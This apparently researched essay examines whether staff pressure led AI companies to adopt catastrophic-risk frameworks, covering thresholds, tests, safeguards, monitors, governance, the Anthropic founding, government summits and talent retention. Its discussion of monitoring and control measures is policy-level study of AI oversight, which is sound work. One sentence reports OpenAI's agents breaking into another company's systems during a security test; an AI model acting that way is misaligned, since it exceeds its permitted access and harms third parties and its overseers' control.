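# Did pressure from staff inside AI companies produce their catastrophic-risk frameworks?

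## What are catastrophic-risk frameworks, and how can staff put pressure on their employer?

A catastrophic-risk framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic 2026). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

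These policies can hold back a product and its revenue, and no law required them when the first ones appeared. One explanation is that the companies' employees pushed for them by arguing internally, choosing where to work, resigning publicly and signing open letters. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a framework commits a company to do and what counts as pressure.

### What a framework contains

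The companies start by choosing a small number of dangers to track. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, including its own improvement. To be listed, a danger must be able to cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be plausible, measurable, new (not possible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and moved it to other company rules. A biased hiring tool would presumably not meet them either.

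Anthropic's list only partly overlaps with OpenAI's. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems entrusted with enough responsibility that they could commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely. Its table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks.

The company defines a capability threshold for each danger, a level of model ability at which its precautions have to change. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at "High" makes an existing way of causing severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at "Critical" introduces an unprecedented way of causing severe harm.

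Testing for such abilities is awkward because companies want a warning before they train a model that can help build a weapon. Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, described the company's approach in May 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. Anthropic sets a red line at the dangerous ability, then writes tests for easier tasks that a model should manage long before it reaches that line. Joseph called these yellow lines. For biological weapons, Anthropic used multiple-choice questions and ran trials to see whether people got further through relevant tasks with Claude than with a search engine.

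The safeguards include training a model to refuse, filters and monitors that catch misuse, and security to prevent theft of the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs them before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise not to train or release a stronger model until stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic made one in its first RSP, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

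Executives make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Ordinary employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can see many of the results and report breaches, but they have no vote.

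### One threshold, from test to safeguard

OpenAI used all these parts in handling its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The threshold at issue was Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, with no human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal from a user. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High.

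On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of testing it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

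In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. Such flaws may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it worked out how to take over both. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the threshold had been met.

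By then OpenAI had most of the safeguards ready. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop a suspicious task midway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at Critical.

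A framework can change what a company does, at real expense, but it leaves a great deal to the company's own judgement. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards to match. While it was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It later declared the threshold met and the safeguards sufficient on the same day. Not every delay came from the framework. A two-week pause in some training followed a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test.

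### Where deciding ends and pressure begins

Staff pressure is action by people who cannot set company policy, aimed at those who can. The definition depends on whether people have that power, whatever they believe. A founder who writes a framework because they fear catastrophe as much as any researcher does is setting policy, not applying staff pressure. The same is true of an executive who agrees with every word of an employees' petition.

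A job title doesn't reliably show whether someone makes the decisions or puts pressure on those who do. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Officer as a member of staff, but the officer is a decider, because he or she proposes changes to the RSP and approves releases. At OpenAI, when the monitoring system raises a top-priority alarm, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People who stop a training run this way are using authority the company gave them. They would be applying pressure if management ordered them to restart it and they refused.

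The distinction matters most at companies where founders and researchers want the same thing. Such a company might have adopted a framework even if its staff had said nothing, so the framework's existence alone is not evidence of who influenced whom.

### Exit, voice and Belfield's two lenses

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), gave the standard names to the two things people can do about an organisation they object to. They can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could readily leave, but once she has left she can no longer argue from inside.

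Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied this line of thought to AI. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and asked why several had succeeded. His "AI community" includes professors, students and campaigners as well as employees, so not every success he counts is a case of staff pressure. He analyses the community in two ways.

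Belfield views AI researchers partly as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow. Nuclear scientists acted as one in the years before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Drawing on earlier scholarship, Belfield gives five conditions under which such experts persuade. First, the issue has to be uncertain and prominent. Second, the experts need access to the people who decide. Third, the subject should offer respected numbers and goals that existing institutions can accept. Fourth, it helps if the experts get involved early, while the questions are still technical. Fifth, they must be credible and more united than their opponents. Belfield judged that AI researchers broadly met all five, with some doubt about how long they would stay united and how long the debate would stay open.

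Under the other lens, they are workers with scarce skills, and their influence depends on bargaining power, which is the ability to harm the other side if there is no agreement and to withstand the harm to oneself. This lens also has five conditions, and Belfield found four of them favourable. Technology companies sell products that need constant upkeep, often to members of the public who follow the news. They depend on skilled people whom they cannot easily replace. Demand for those people exceeded supply, though estimates of the supply ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. The workers also seemed willing to act together. The exception was the structure of bargaining, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

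Employers knew that researchers were scarce. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who in 2019 advised researchers to vote with their feet because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

### What has changed since 2020

Experts now have better evidence about catastrophic risk. The respected numbers Belfield had in mind measured bias and error rates. Companies have since begun to measure extreme dangers too, so a researcher worried about catastrophe can point to a result like Astra's, whereas a researcher in 2019 had mostly arguments.

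Belfield expected the terms of the debate to become fixed, and legislation has partly fixed them. According to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. Regulation gives employees someone outside the company to complain to. It also gives companies a reason other than staff pressure to keep a framework, so it is harder to tell whether staff pressure explains their recent conduct than their conduct in 2023.

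The rules on speaking out have loosened, at least on paper. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which an employee agrees not to criticise the company, and Anthropic now promises not to use these agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. But staff access to information has narrowed. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, partly because the company has grown so much, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

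Staff leverage depends on how scarce their skills are. In May 2024 Joseph still named people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks. He also said that once a model reaches a threshold, the company's revenue depends on whether it can deploy the model safely. If that is right, a framework gives safety staff more leverage, because the company cannot ship without their work. But AI is starting to do that work too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. An employer that can use its models to do research can keep operating through a walkout that would have crippled it in 2020. Junior researchers would probably lose their leverage first.

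### The channels of pressure

Staff at an AI company have roughly six ways to press:

- Internal argument, in meetings, memos and formal reports of breaches. This is voice at its plainest. It costs the employee little and leaves hardly any public trace.
- Refusal of work, where someone stays but declines a task. In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as "veto players", people whose agreement a change requires. That suits blocking a project that needs their hands. It is less use for obtaining a new policy, which only managers can adopt.
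- Choice of employer. A researcher who turns down a company she thinks careless has used exit before ever joining. She may tell no one why, and the company may see only that hiring has become harder.
- Resignation, which becomes voice as well if the person explains it in public. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.
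- Open letters, which threaten a company's reputation and spread the risk over many signers. About 3,000 Google employees signed one in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.
- Disclosure to the press or to regulators, who can impose costs that employees cannot. The legal danger to the employee is usually greatest here.

Letters and resignations can be traced to names and dates, but a private conversation that changed a chief executive's mind may never become known. Any history of staff pressure will therefore give more weight to public episodes, whether or not they had the most influence.

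### Four tests of whether pressure worked

A company may do what its employees pressed for, but for other reasons. Four tests help distinguish these cases from ones where the pressure was a cause.

The easiest test to apply is timing, or whether the pressure came before the decision. A letter that staff signed after executives had settled on a framework cannot have caused the framework, though it may have led to a later revision.

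Another factor is fit, meaning whether the company granted what its staff had asked for. If researchers demand the right to warn the public and the company responds with a new test for biological weapons, their demand is a weak explanation for the test, even if the test is a good one.

A third kind of evidence is whether the people who decided, or documents from the time, credit the staff. Companies do sometimes acknowledge influences. OpenAI credits competitors in footnotes to its 2025 framework, noting that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing dangers. A similar credit to employees would be some evidence that they had influence, though some executives like to flatter their staff. Silence would be weaker evidence that they had none, since few managers admit publicly that they gave in to pressure.

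The last test is a comparison with companies whose staff applied no such pressure. If one of them adopted a similar framework at about the same time, pressure was not necessary, though it may still have played a part elsewhere. The comparison works best for frameworks from 2023 and early 2024, because companies that joined METR's list of twelve later had published examples to copy, and some had legislation to prepare for.

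## Who devised the first frameworks, and were staff behind them?

Employees can be behind a company policy in different ways. They may demand it from reluctant managers, which is staff pressure. They may write it because their managers asked them to, which is ordinary work. Or they may bring in an outside proposal they support, which involves pressure only if someone in charge needed persuading.

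A small circle of people, many of them former colleagues at OpenAI, contributed a lot to the first three frameworks. Several were employees at one point and founders or outside advisers a few years later, so it takes care to say in which capacity they acted.

### The split at OpenAI

In December 2020 seven senior employees left OpenAI together to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research, his sister Daniela had managed several teams, and Jack Clark had run policy.

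Their early explanations were mild. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a few people who agreed about AI and its safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as scaling plus safety, where scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. They had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted one devoted entirely to it. He gave Fortune (2023) much the same account, saying the group believed more firmly than most of OpenAI that models would keep improving with scale and that scale alone would not be enough.

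Neither interview gives much sense of the quarrel at OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei and his co-founders fundamentally disagreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people about the break for The Atlantic, and Long Yue summarised his findings in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn in *A Rupture That Changed the AI Landscape* (2026). Roose traces the distrust to 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. Two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested auctioning governments the rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Amodei wrote to them that December that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic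 that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.

Some later disputes were more mundane. Amodei came to believe that Altman had given him an incomplete list of the customers approved to try GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Other disputes concerned safety directly. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer AGI project came close to success, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Microsoft was negotiating a $1 billion investment, and Amodei wanted to make sure it could not veto a takeover that put the promise into effect. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree.

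These efforts, which Hirschman would call voice, had mixed results. The auction plan lapsed because Microsoft's money arrived, and Amodei's objection may have had little to do with it. His safety team seems to have had more effect in 2019. According to a report in The Information that the Chinese portal Ifeng (2026) translated, the team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment for months, though the deal still went through.

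Critics dispute the founders' version in two ways, the first of which concerns motive. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer. She found plenty of evidence that the group thought OpenAI was careless about safety. She also found personal slights and power struggles, above all between Amodei and Brockman, and a constant feeling of being overlooked. These motives can coexist, and people who thought their employer was endangering the world would probably have clashed with its management.

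The other criticism is about conduct and is harder to answer. The people who left over safety had built much of what they feared. In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic* (2024), a filmed conversation among the seven, they recall that OpenAI's research on scaling began inside Amodei's safety team. They needed larger models because they wanted to train models on people's judgements of their answers, and the models of the time were not capable enough to learn from those judgements. But every competitor also learned from GPT-3 what scale could do, and Anthropic then became a competitor too. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Amodei defended Anthropic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, saying that it held back its first Claude model for roughly six months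 before ChatGPT appeared, partly to avoid starting a race.

Whatever their motives, the founders gained control over company decisions by leaving OpenAI. Amodei could run a research programme there, but he could only argue for his views on funding and company strategy. At Anthropic he was chief executive. One of the seven recalls in the video that he had been reluctant to go, doubted that the world needed another AI lab, and argued for a long time for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. He lost that argument, but he was now one of the people making the decisions. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes the same group as leading one of the world's most valuable companies. So Anthropic's founders were not giving in to staff pressure when they adopted a framework in 2023, which was at most a late result of pressure that had failed at OpenAI.

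### The RSP

The founders' account of the RSP starts with a conversation in late 2022 between Amodei and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with him at OpenAI. (The transcript of Anthropic's video does not label its speakers, but the one describing this conversation is evidently Amodei.) Their first idea was to stop scaling at a fixed point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed strange because a company would eventually have to lift it, so they moved to a series of thresholds with stricter precautions at each.

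Amodei thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a policy from a rival, so a third party should design it. Christiano did so, changing many features, while Anthropic worked on its own version.

The third party was ARC Evals, a group within Christiano's Alignment Research Center that became independent in December 2023 under the name METR. ARC Evals set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which called for thresholds, tests, safeguards, readiness to pause, and accountability, so that outsiders could check whether a company kept its commitments.

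METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content. It thanks Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, with three goals. The first was to get companies to develop protections faster. He reasoned that a company that had publicly called a model with certain abilities unsafe without certain protections would work hard on them, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that governments could later require, on the theory that lawmakers find it easier to mandate what companies already do. The third was to build a shared understanding of how dangerous AI systems were becoming and what might be done about it.

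Karnofsky insists that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was. METR's text partly supports him. METR asked companies to be prepared to pause, but it also suggested an escape clause for a company that thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. Karnofsky also admits that he did not expect every commitment to be achievable. He thought companies knew better than he did what they could manage and would push back on the rest. Negotiators treat opening offers the same way, which suggests that he was bargaining with the companies for safety, as a staff campaign might have done.

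But he had unusually close ties to Anthropic for an outsider. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. About a year after Anthropic adopted its RSP, he began to spend much of his time advising the company on it, and in January 2025 he joined full-time with the RSP as his main job. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The idea went from Dario Amodei to Christiano, his former colleague, and came back with his brother-in-law's help, so it stayed among people who already had ties to him.

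The accounts also conflict on the order of events. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR published its post on 26 September, with a footnote citing an Anthropic blog post as an existing discussion of responsible scaling. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a contemporary discussion of METR's post, also places the post just after the RSP. The founders, however, remember publishing a month or two after Christiano announced the concept. They may be thinking of a private version, since METR had been consulting with several parties before its post. The order hardly matters for the question of who had the idea, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about what founders remember in a promotional video.

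Anthropic's employees helped write its framework. Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours that many of his colleagues had worked on the design in detail. The founders recall that it went through more drafts than any other document, and that Dario Amodei wrote at least one of them. However, in the video extracts transcribed in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Daniela Amodei attributes the big ideas to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared and so many others", a list that includes the founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan.

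There is no sign that employees had to push for a framework. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued publicly for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), but that was in October, after Anthropic had adopted one. There is better evidence that the policy influenced staffing. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei called the RSP a formal directive of Anthropic's board. He said that teams including security, red-teaming and interpretability had had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its requirements in time.

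By the tests in the previous section, the RSP is a weak example of staff pressure. The timing can't rule pressure out, since nobody outside knows what employees were saying in 2022. The fit is good, because safety researchers got a policy that many of them wanted. But the people who made the decision credit one another and Christiano, and they had wanted something like it from the start. The best description is that the chief executive helped start the idea, outsiders with close ties to the company developed it, and founders and staff wrote it up together.

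Outsiders proposed stronger policies. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), published by GovAI, proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of safety tests should pause, and that other developers should then pause related work too. In one version, companies would agree to this collectively. In another, a single auditor would test all their models. Anthropic adopted a policy that bound only itself, which is slight evidence that the company, rather than outsiders, chose the terms.

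### Where the tests came from

Employees have a better claim to an earlier step, the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities. One commenter on *Anthropic leadership conversation* remembers being on the team that came up with such tests in the spring of 2022, and thinks the idea came mostly from two colleagues, Beth Barnes and Jade Leung. The commenter says the team then began promoting it inside and outside the company, and that work had begun at all three leading companies by that summer. Another commenter remembers Leung and a colleague named Jan proposing the tests in April 2022.

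Barnes and Leung were at OpenAI in those years. Barnes left, and by June 2022 she had started the project that became METR. These are recollections from people who say they are unsure of the details, and the first commenter acknowledges that the idea might have come from Anthropic. If they are roughly right, employees invented the frameworks' central component before any company had a framework. One of them then developed it outside the companies, and an independent group later advised the companies on it.

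That sequence doesn't fit neatly into the categories of exit and voice. Barnes seems to have left to do the work somewhere better suited to it, and nothing in these recollections suggests she was protesting. But her leaving may have helped the frameworks more than a protest would have, because a competitor can adopt a nonprofit's test without seeming to follow OpenAI. Amodei had reasoned the same way about the RSP.

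### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Two OpenAI teams from 2023 are easy to confuse. In July the company announced Superalignment, a research team led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, partly to attract recruits. The team was to work on the long-term research problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. On 26 October OpenAI announced Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. Madry's team was to test models for catastrophic dangers and write a "risk-informed development policy". OpenAI published the policy on 18 December as the Preparedness Framework.

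OpenAI promised its framework three weeks before its board fired Altman on 17 November, and published it afterwards. Altman was back within days, after nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Because the promise came before the crisis, the framework is unlikely to have begun as a concession to employees worried by it.

Safety played some part in the crisis. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* excerpts an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article describes Altman as seemingly trying to get around safety processes to move faster. OpenAI's board had found that he had not been forthcoming with it about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should control AGI.

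But Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, with a vote on whether Altman kept his job. By the definition used here he was a decider, even when he voiced employees' worries. The fight over who was in charge of OpenAI may have affected the framework's details. The December text let the board reverse decisions by the company's leadership, but linking that to the crisis is a guess.

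OpenAI gave other reasons in October. It tied its work on extreme risks to the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House in July, and to the coming AI summit in Britain. It also had Anthropic's example from five weeks earlier. Amodei claims this as a success for what he calls a race to the top. In *Anthropic leadership conversation* he says that the three most prominent AI companies all had an RSP of their own within a few months of Anthropic's, though Google DeepMind took eight months. Commenters there doubt that Anthropic deserves so much credit, at least for the testing, which they think its rivals were already doing.

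Staff wrote the Preparedness Framework, after management set up a team and gave it the job. It is much less clear whether staff demanded it. A demand is plausible, because employees had been promoting dangerous-capability tests since 2022 and the framework relied on them. But no petition or public ultimatum for such a policy came before October 2023, and OpenAI credited governments in its announcement. Private arguments by safety staff may well have made the decision easier, but they would have added to pressure from the White House, the British government and a competitor, and it's hard to see how anyone could now separate the effect of each.

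### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe introduced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan led work on AI safety and alignment, King worked on responsibility, and Dafoe, who had founded GovAI, led work on frontier safety and governance. They said the framework was meant to prepare for future models, because the dangers it covered were beyond the abilities of current ones, and they planned to have it fully working by early 2025.

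In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and many co-authors had prepared the way with a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. The co-authors included Dafoe, Leung from OpenAI, Clark from Anthropic, and Christiano, which shows how small the circle of people working on this was. Four months before the first RSP, people from all the leading companies had already endorsed the view that developers should test for extreme dangers and act on the results.

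Top management did not need persuading either. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours recalled in May 2024 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly said the company would produce something in the spirit of an RSP. Hassabis had been talking about the risks of AGI since before he founded the company. Google's executives above him may have needed more convincing, because a framework would apply to products across a very large business. If so, Dragan, King and Dafoe would have been putting pressure on their superiors while holding authority over their own teams. That is a plausible inference from the company's structure, but no testimony supports it.

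Google DeepMind is the clearest case of staff writing the framework. Specialists in the subject drafted a policy that their chief executive had promised. The timing also suggests a motive unrelated to employees, because four days after the policy came out, Google signed an international agreement to publish this kind of document.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments were already involved by July 2023, when companies agreed at the White House to test their models for a list of dangers that included self-replication, as METR noted in its proposal. By the time METR published the proposal in September, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had publicly discussed responsible scaling. METR said it had designed RSPs for companies and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

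The British government was preparing a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November. Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, and in late October her department issued guidance on what such policies might contain, including a section on "responsible capability scaling". (*Responsible Scaling*, a later paper from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with government guidance and judged the company's risk thresholds probably too high.) The summit gave OpenAI a deadline and an audience. Anthropic's idea for a policy goes back to 2022, so it cannot have come from the summit, though the summit may have affected when the company published.

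Several companies received the request at the same time, so it works as a rough experiment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all replied. Anthropic had a finished framework and OpenAI was preparing one, while the others mostly described what they were already doing. A polite government request was evidently not enough to make a company produce a framework if it had no plans for one.

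Companies made firmer commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They also agreed to publish a framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The agreement could not be enforced, but a company that failed to publish would be breaking a specific promise with a known deadline, and would face the kind of embarrassment Karnofsky had been counting on.

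### Meta, Amazon and xAI

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025. Amazon followed on 10 February, as the Paris summit opened, and xAI published a draft the same day. All three had signed the Seoul commitments, and the dates are unlikely to be a coincidence.

No public campaign by employees for a framework preceded publication at Meta, Amazon or xAI. None of the three had a group working on catastrophic risk as large or as prominent as those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although reliable counts of safety staff are hard to find and "safety" can cover anything from content moderation to alignment research. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team in late 2023, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, openly ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Amazon's closest tie to the subject was probably its multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic. xAI was a young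 company with a small safety group, advised by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety.

By 2025, then, a company could adopt a framework without its staff asking for one. Comparing companies gives more support to staff influence in 2023 and early 2024, when the first to adopt frameworks were those with the most safety researchers. Those companies also had the leaders most worried about catastrophe, which makes the effects of staff and leaders hard to separate. Such leaders hire safety researchers, and safety researchers prefer to work for them, so a company with one nearly always has the other.

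xAI is the one case that begins to pull them apart. Its founder, Elon Musk, had been warning about AI catastrophe for a decade, yet the company had few safety staff, and it produced only a draft, at the deadline. That would suggest that a worried leader is not enough and that a company also needs people who can turn the worry into thresholds and tests. It is a single case with an obvious alternative explanation, because xAI was founded only in 2023 and was busy catching up. But it fits what happened elsewhere. In the first frameworks, the employees' expertise is much easier to find than their threats. Barnes and Leung worked on tests, Shevlane and his co-authors made the case for using them, and Madry's team wrote a policy around them, mostly for managers who had already decided that they wanted one.

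## Did competition for alignment researchers reward companies for adopting frameworks?

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, can put pressure on a company by choosing where to work. If enough of them prefer careful employers, it is in a company's interest to publish a catastrophic-risk framework even if nobody on its staff asks for one.

Four things have to be true for this to work:

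1. Few people can do alignment research, and the company needs them.
2. Some of them choose employers by how seriously a company takes safety.
3. A published framework tells them something about that.
4. Competitors publish frameworks too, so as not to lose people.

There is good evidence that alignment researchers are scarce and some evidence that they care about an employer's safety record. There is much less evidence that they see a framework as improving that record, or that rival companies copied frameworks to appeal to them.

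### Scarce, but does the company need them?

AI researchers were highly paid well before the first frameworks. Belfield (2020) cites a New York Times report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Safety staff are a small part of this workforce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

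Olson complained that companies spend so little on safety, which suggests that they might not miss the few people who work on it. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called his departure the latest in a long line of such exits. OpenAI kept growing throughout this period.

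Still, alignment research has commercial uses. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which ChatGPT depended on. If Joseph is right that revenue comes to depend on safeguards, a framework also makes a company more dependent on its safety staff.

### Where researchers went

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through its own database. The firm counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had the highest share, at 80%. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost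 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire's report also advertises its database, though the firm cautioned that some of this flow was to be expected. Anthropic was the fashionable start-up, and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team for others to recruit from. If the ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, company size would also skew them, since a bigger company has more people to lose.

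*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

| Company | First framework | SignalFire: still there after two years | Nolan: hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 80% | 22 (2025) |
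| OpenAI | December 2023 | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 78% | 12 (spring 2023), 2 (summer 2026) |
| Meta | February 2025 | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads on both measures, but retention at the other companies doesn't follow the order in which they adopted frameworks. DeepMind's retention was nearly as high as Anthropic's, although it had no framework for much of the period. OpenAI published a framework five months before DeepMind did, but its retention was lower. Everyone in SignalFire's sample joined before September 2023, so a framework can't have attracted them, though it may have helped to keep them.

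Hires per departure can mislead, because a company that is hiring fast scores well even if many people leave. According to Nolan, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. If those averages held in 2025, the ratios imply that departures equaled roughly 7% of Anthropic's start-of-year staff and 21% of OpenAI's, so growth doesn't explain the whole gap. But much of Anthropic's staff was new, and new employees have had little time to become unhappy.

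A more serious problem is that neither firm separates safety staff from other employees, so the figures would hardly change if a company lost its entire alignment team.

### What safety researchers said

For safety staff, the evidence is a list of departures and a few stated reasons rather than attrition rates. After Sutskever and Leike, the leaders of Superalignment, resigned in May 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. All ten left within nine months of OpenAI publishing its Preparedness Framework, so the framework did not keep them at the company, whatever its effect on recruitment.

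Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI. *The Breaking Point* (2025) quotes his announcement that he was joining "to continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment but that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

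So some researchers do judge employers by safety. But Leike and Kokotajlo were judging OpenAI's conduct, which they had seen from inside, and they would have learned little from a policy document. A framework should matter more to someone who has never worked at the company and has to rely on what it publishes.

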